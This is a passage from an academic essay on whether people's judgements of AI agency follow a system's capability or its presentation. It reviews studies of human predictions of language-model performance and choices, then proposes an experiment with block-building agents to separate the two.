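The systems that Ladak and colleagues chose would be hard to compare on goal-directed capability, because no single test suits a vacuum cleaner, a self-driving car and Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy. Thirty agents built on language models could all attempt the same tasks, but they would differ from each other much less than those systems do. A weak correlation between perceived agency and capability among the thirty would therefore not rule out a stronger one across a wider range of systems.

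### Ratings over time

The only close comparison suggests that ratings do not rise with capability. In the two surveys by Chen and colleagues, cognitive ratings of language models fell between November 2024 and August 2025, while the best models' time horizons would have grown about 2.4-fold, given a doubling time of about seven months.

This is weaker evidence against the capability view than it looks. The two groups of raters differed, and none of the compared items mentioned goals. Both surveys were also about language models in general, and raters who rarely used chatbots may not have known that the newest ones had improved.

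Their standards may have changed too. Someone who rated a model's reasoning 6 out of 7 for writing a decent school essay might later expect much more from a model for the same score. Ratings would then reflect how a system compares with people's expectations, and could stay level or fall even as systems improved. Researchers could check this by showing the same people unlabelled work from an old model and a new one on the same day. If people rated the new model higher, a flat trend in the yearly surveys would not rule out the view that perceived agency tracks capability.

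### Predicting where a system will succeed

Another approach is to compare people's predictions of what a system will get right with its results. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) come closest to a direct test in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, although they asked about correct answers, not agency. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 kinds of task.

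Most randomly chosen pairs of questions produced no revision. When people did revise, the questions usually seemed related, such as one on chemistry and one on metabolism. The researchers trained a small language model on the answers to stand in for people. It predicted that they would change their minds 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

They then compared these simulated expectations with the answers of eight real models. A prediction scores well if it gives a high chance to answers that turn out right and a low chance to those that turn out wrong. In cautious settings such as medicine, wrong answers should count for more, so the researchers varied their weight. These are the scores for four of the models:

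| Model | Right and wrong answers count equally | Wrong answers count 99 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable model tested, matched people's expectations best when all answers counted equally and worst when mistakes were heavily penalized. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people can become overconfident in larger models. For instance, Llama-2 correctly tracked players' positions in a question about a soccer team, which made people more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

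The reversal is small, though, and may have a simpler explanation. When wrong answers count 99 times as much, the score depends mainly on how confident people were in the model on questions it got wrong. A score of about 0.38 means they gave it a roughly 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, and this was almost the same for every model. Someone who gave every model a 62% chance on every question would get scores similar to the reported ones in both columns, with GPT-4 doing better in the first because it was right more often. The results therefore give little sign that people's expectations distinguished strong models from weak ones.

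Participants saw only one answer from an unnamed model, so they could hardly have done much better. Someone who has used two chatbots for months may well know which is more capable. All the models are old, and answering one question correctly is much simpler than pursuing a goal over many steps.

People can also misjudge what a model will choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants made decisions and predicted what GPT-4o would choose for a human user. The researchers scored the average prediction from 0, if it matched the average human choice, to 1, if it matched the model's. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. If people chose 40 on average and GPT-4o chose 60, a score of 0.20 would mean an average prediction of 44. People seem to have assumed that the model would choose much as they did.

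This weakens the argument that ascribing goals helps people predict AI systems. An interpretivist can reply that the participants ascribed the wrong goals, and that the right ones would have predicted GPT-4o's choices well. That may be right, but then the intentional stance can work in principle while the person taking it still predicts badly.

Experience with a system doesn't reliably correct these errors. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people overestimated AI agents' abilities relative to their own and saw the agents as a single general intelligence, even when the evidence suggested otherwise. But people later underestimated a system if it showed weaknesses early on. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes experiments in which people became especially averse to a forecasting algorithm after watching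 it work, even when they saw it beat a human forecaster.

People also overestimate how much AI will help them. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants expected AI assistance to speed up 18 of 24 tasks, but it made only three significantly faster. The speedup depends on the person as well as the system, so this result is weak evidence about how people judge the system alone.

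Most of these errors are about how capable AI is, but the capability view concerns how people rank systems by capability. A person could overestimate every system by the same amount and still rank them correctly. None of these studies tested whether people can correctly rank several known systems by how well they pursue a goal.

### A study that could decide the matter

A decisive study would vary behaviour and presentation separately. Researchers could have 30 AI agents build towers from simulated blocks, as Everitt and colleagues did. The researchers would first run each agent many times to measure how well it builds, how fully it uses its abilities and how much assuming it has a goal improves predictions of its moves.

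In one half of the study, raters would watch plain animations of the blocks moving, with no names, faces or messages. The animations would have the same style and length and differ only in the agent's behaviour. In the other half, raters would see the same run presented in different ways. A metal gripper or a humanlike hand might move the blocks, and a short text might introduce the agent as a tool or a companion. Some versions would include friendly remarks. These should reveal nothing about the task, because explaining a good plan would also be evidence of the agent's ability.

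Each rater should watch several runs by an agent, since a careless agent will sometimes do well by luck. They would then rate the agent separately on planning, self-control, working towards a goal and wanting to reach it. They would also predict the agent's next moves, with a small payment for accuracy, so researchers could test whether people who ascribe more agency to an agent also predict its moves better.

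Interpretivism is a theory of what goals are, so it doesn't predict how people will answer. But it does imply which answers would be correct, which the last column shows:

| Comparison | Capability view | Presentation view | Correct ratings for an interpretivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same presentation, but one agent builds higher towers | Higher for the better builder | No difference | Higher for whichever agent the goal predicts better |
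| Same run, but one version looks and sounds human | Little or no difference | Higher for the humanlike version | No difference |
| Same presentation, but one agent builds well and erratically, the other modestly and predictably | Higher for the better builder | No difference | Higher for the predictable one |

Behaviour and presentation will probably both matter, so the researchers would need to compare the size of their effects. The comparison is fair only if both vary about as much as they do among real products. If the agents ranged from useless to perfect while their presentations differed only in the colour of a gripper, behaviour would easily have the larger effect.

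The results would not settle the dispute between interpretivists and realists, but one more condition could show which of them ordinary raters resemble. After the raters had watched an agent and predicted its moves, the researchers would tell half of them that it looks up each move in a table covering every possible arrangement of the blocks. The agent's behaviour would not change, and its goal would predict its moves just as well. If the ratings stayed the same, people would be judging agency as interpretivists do. If they fell sharply, people would be treating the way a system produces its behaviour as part of agency, as Fodor did.
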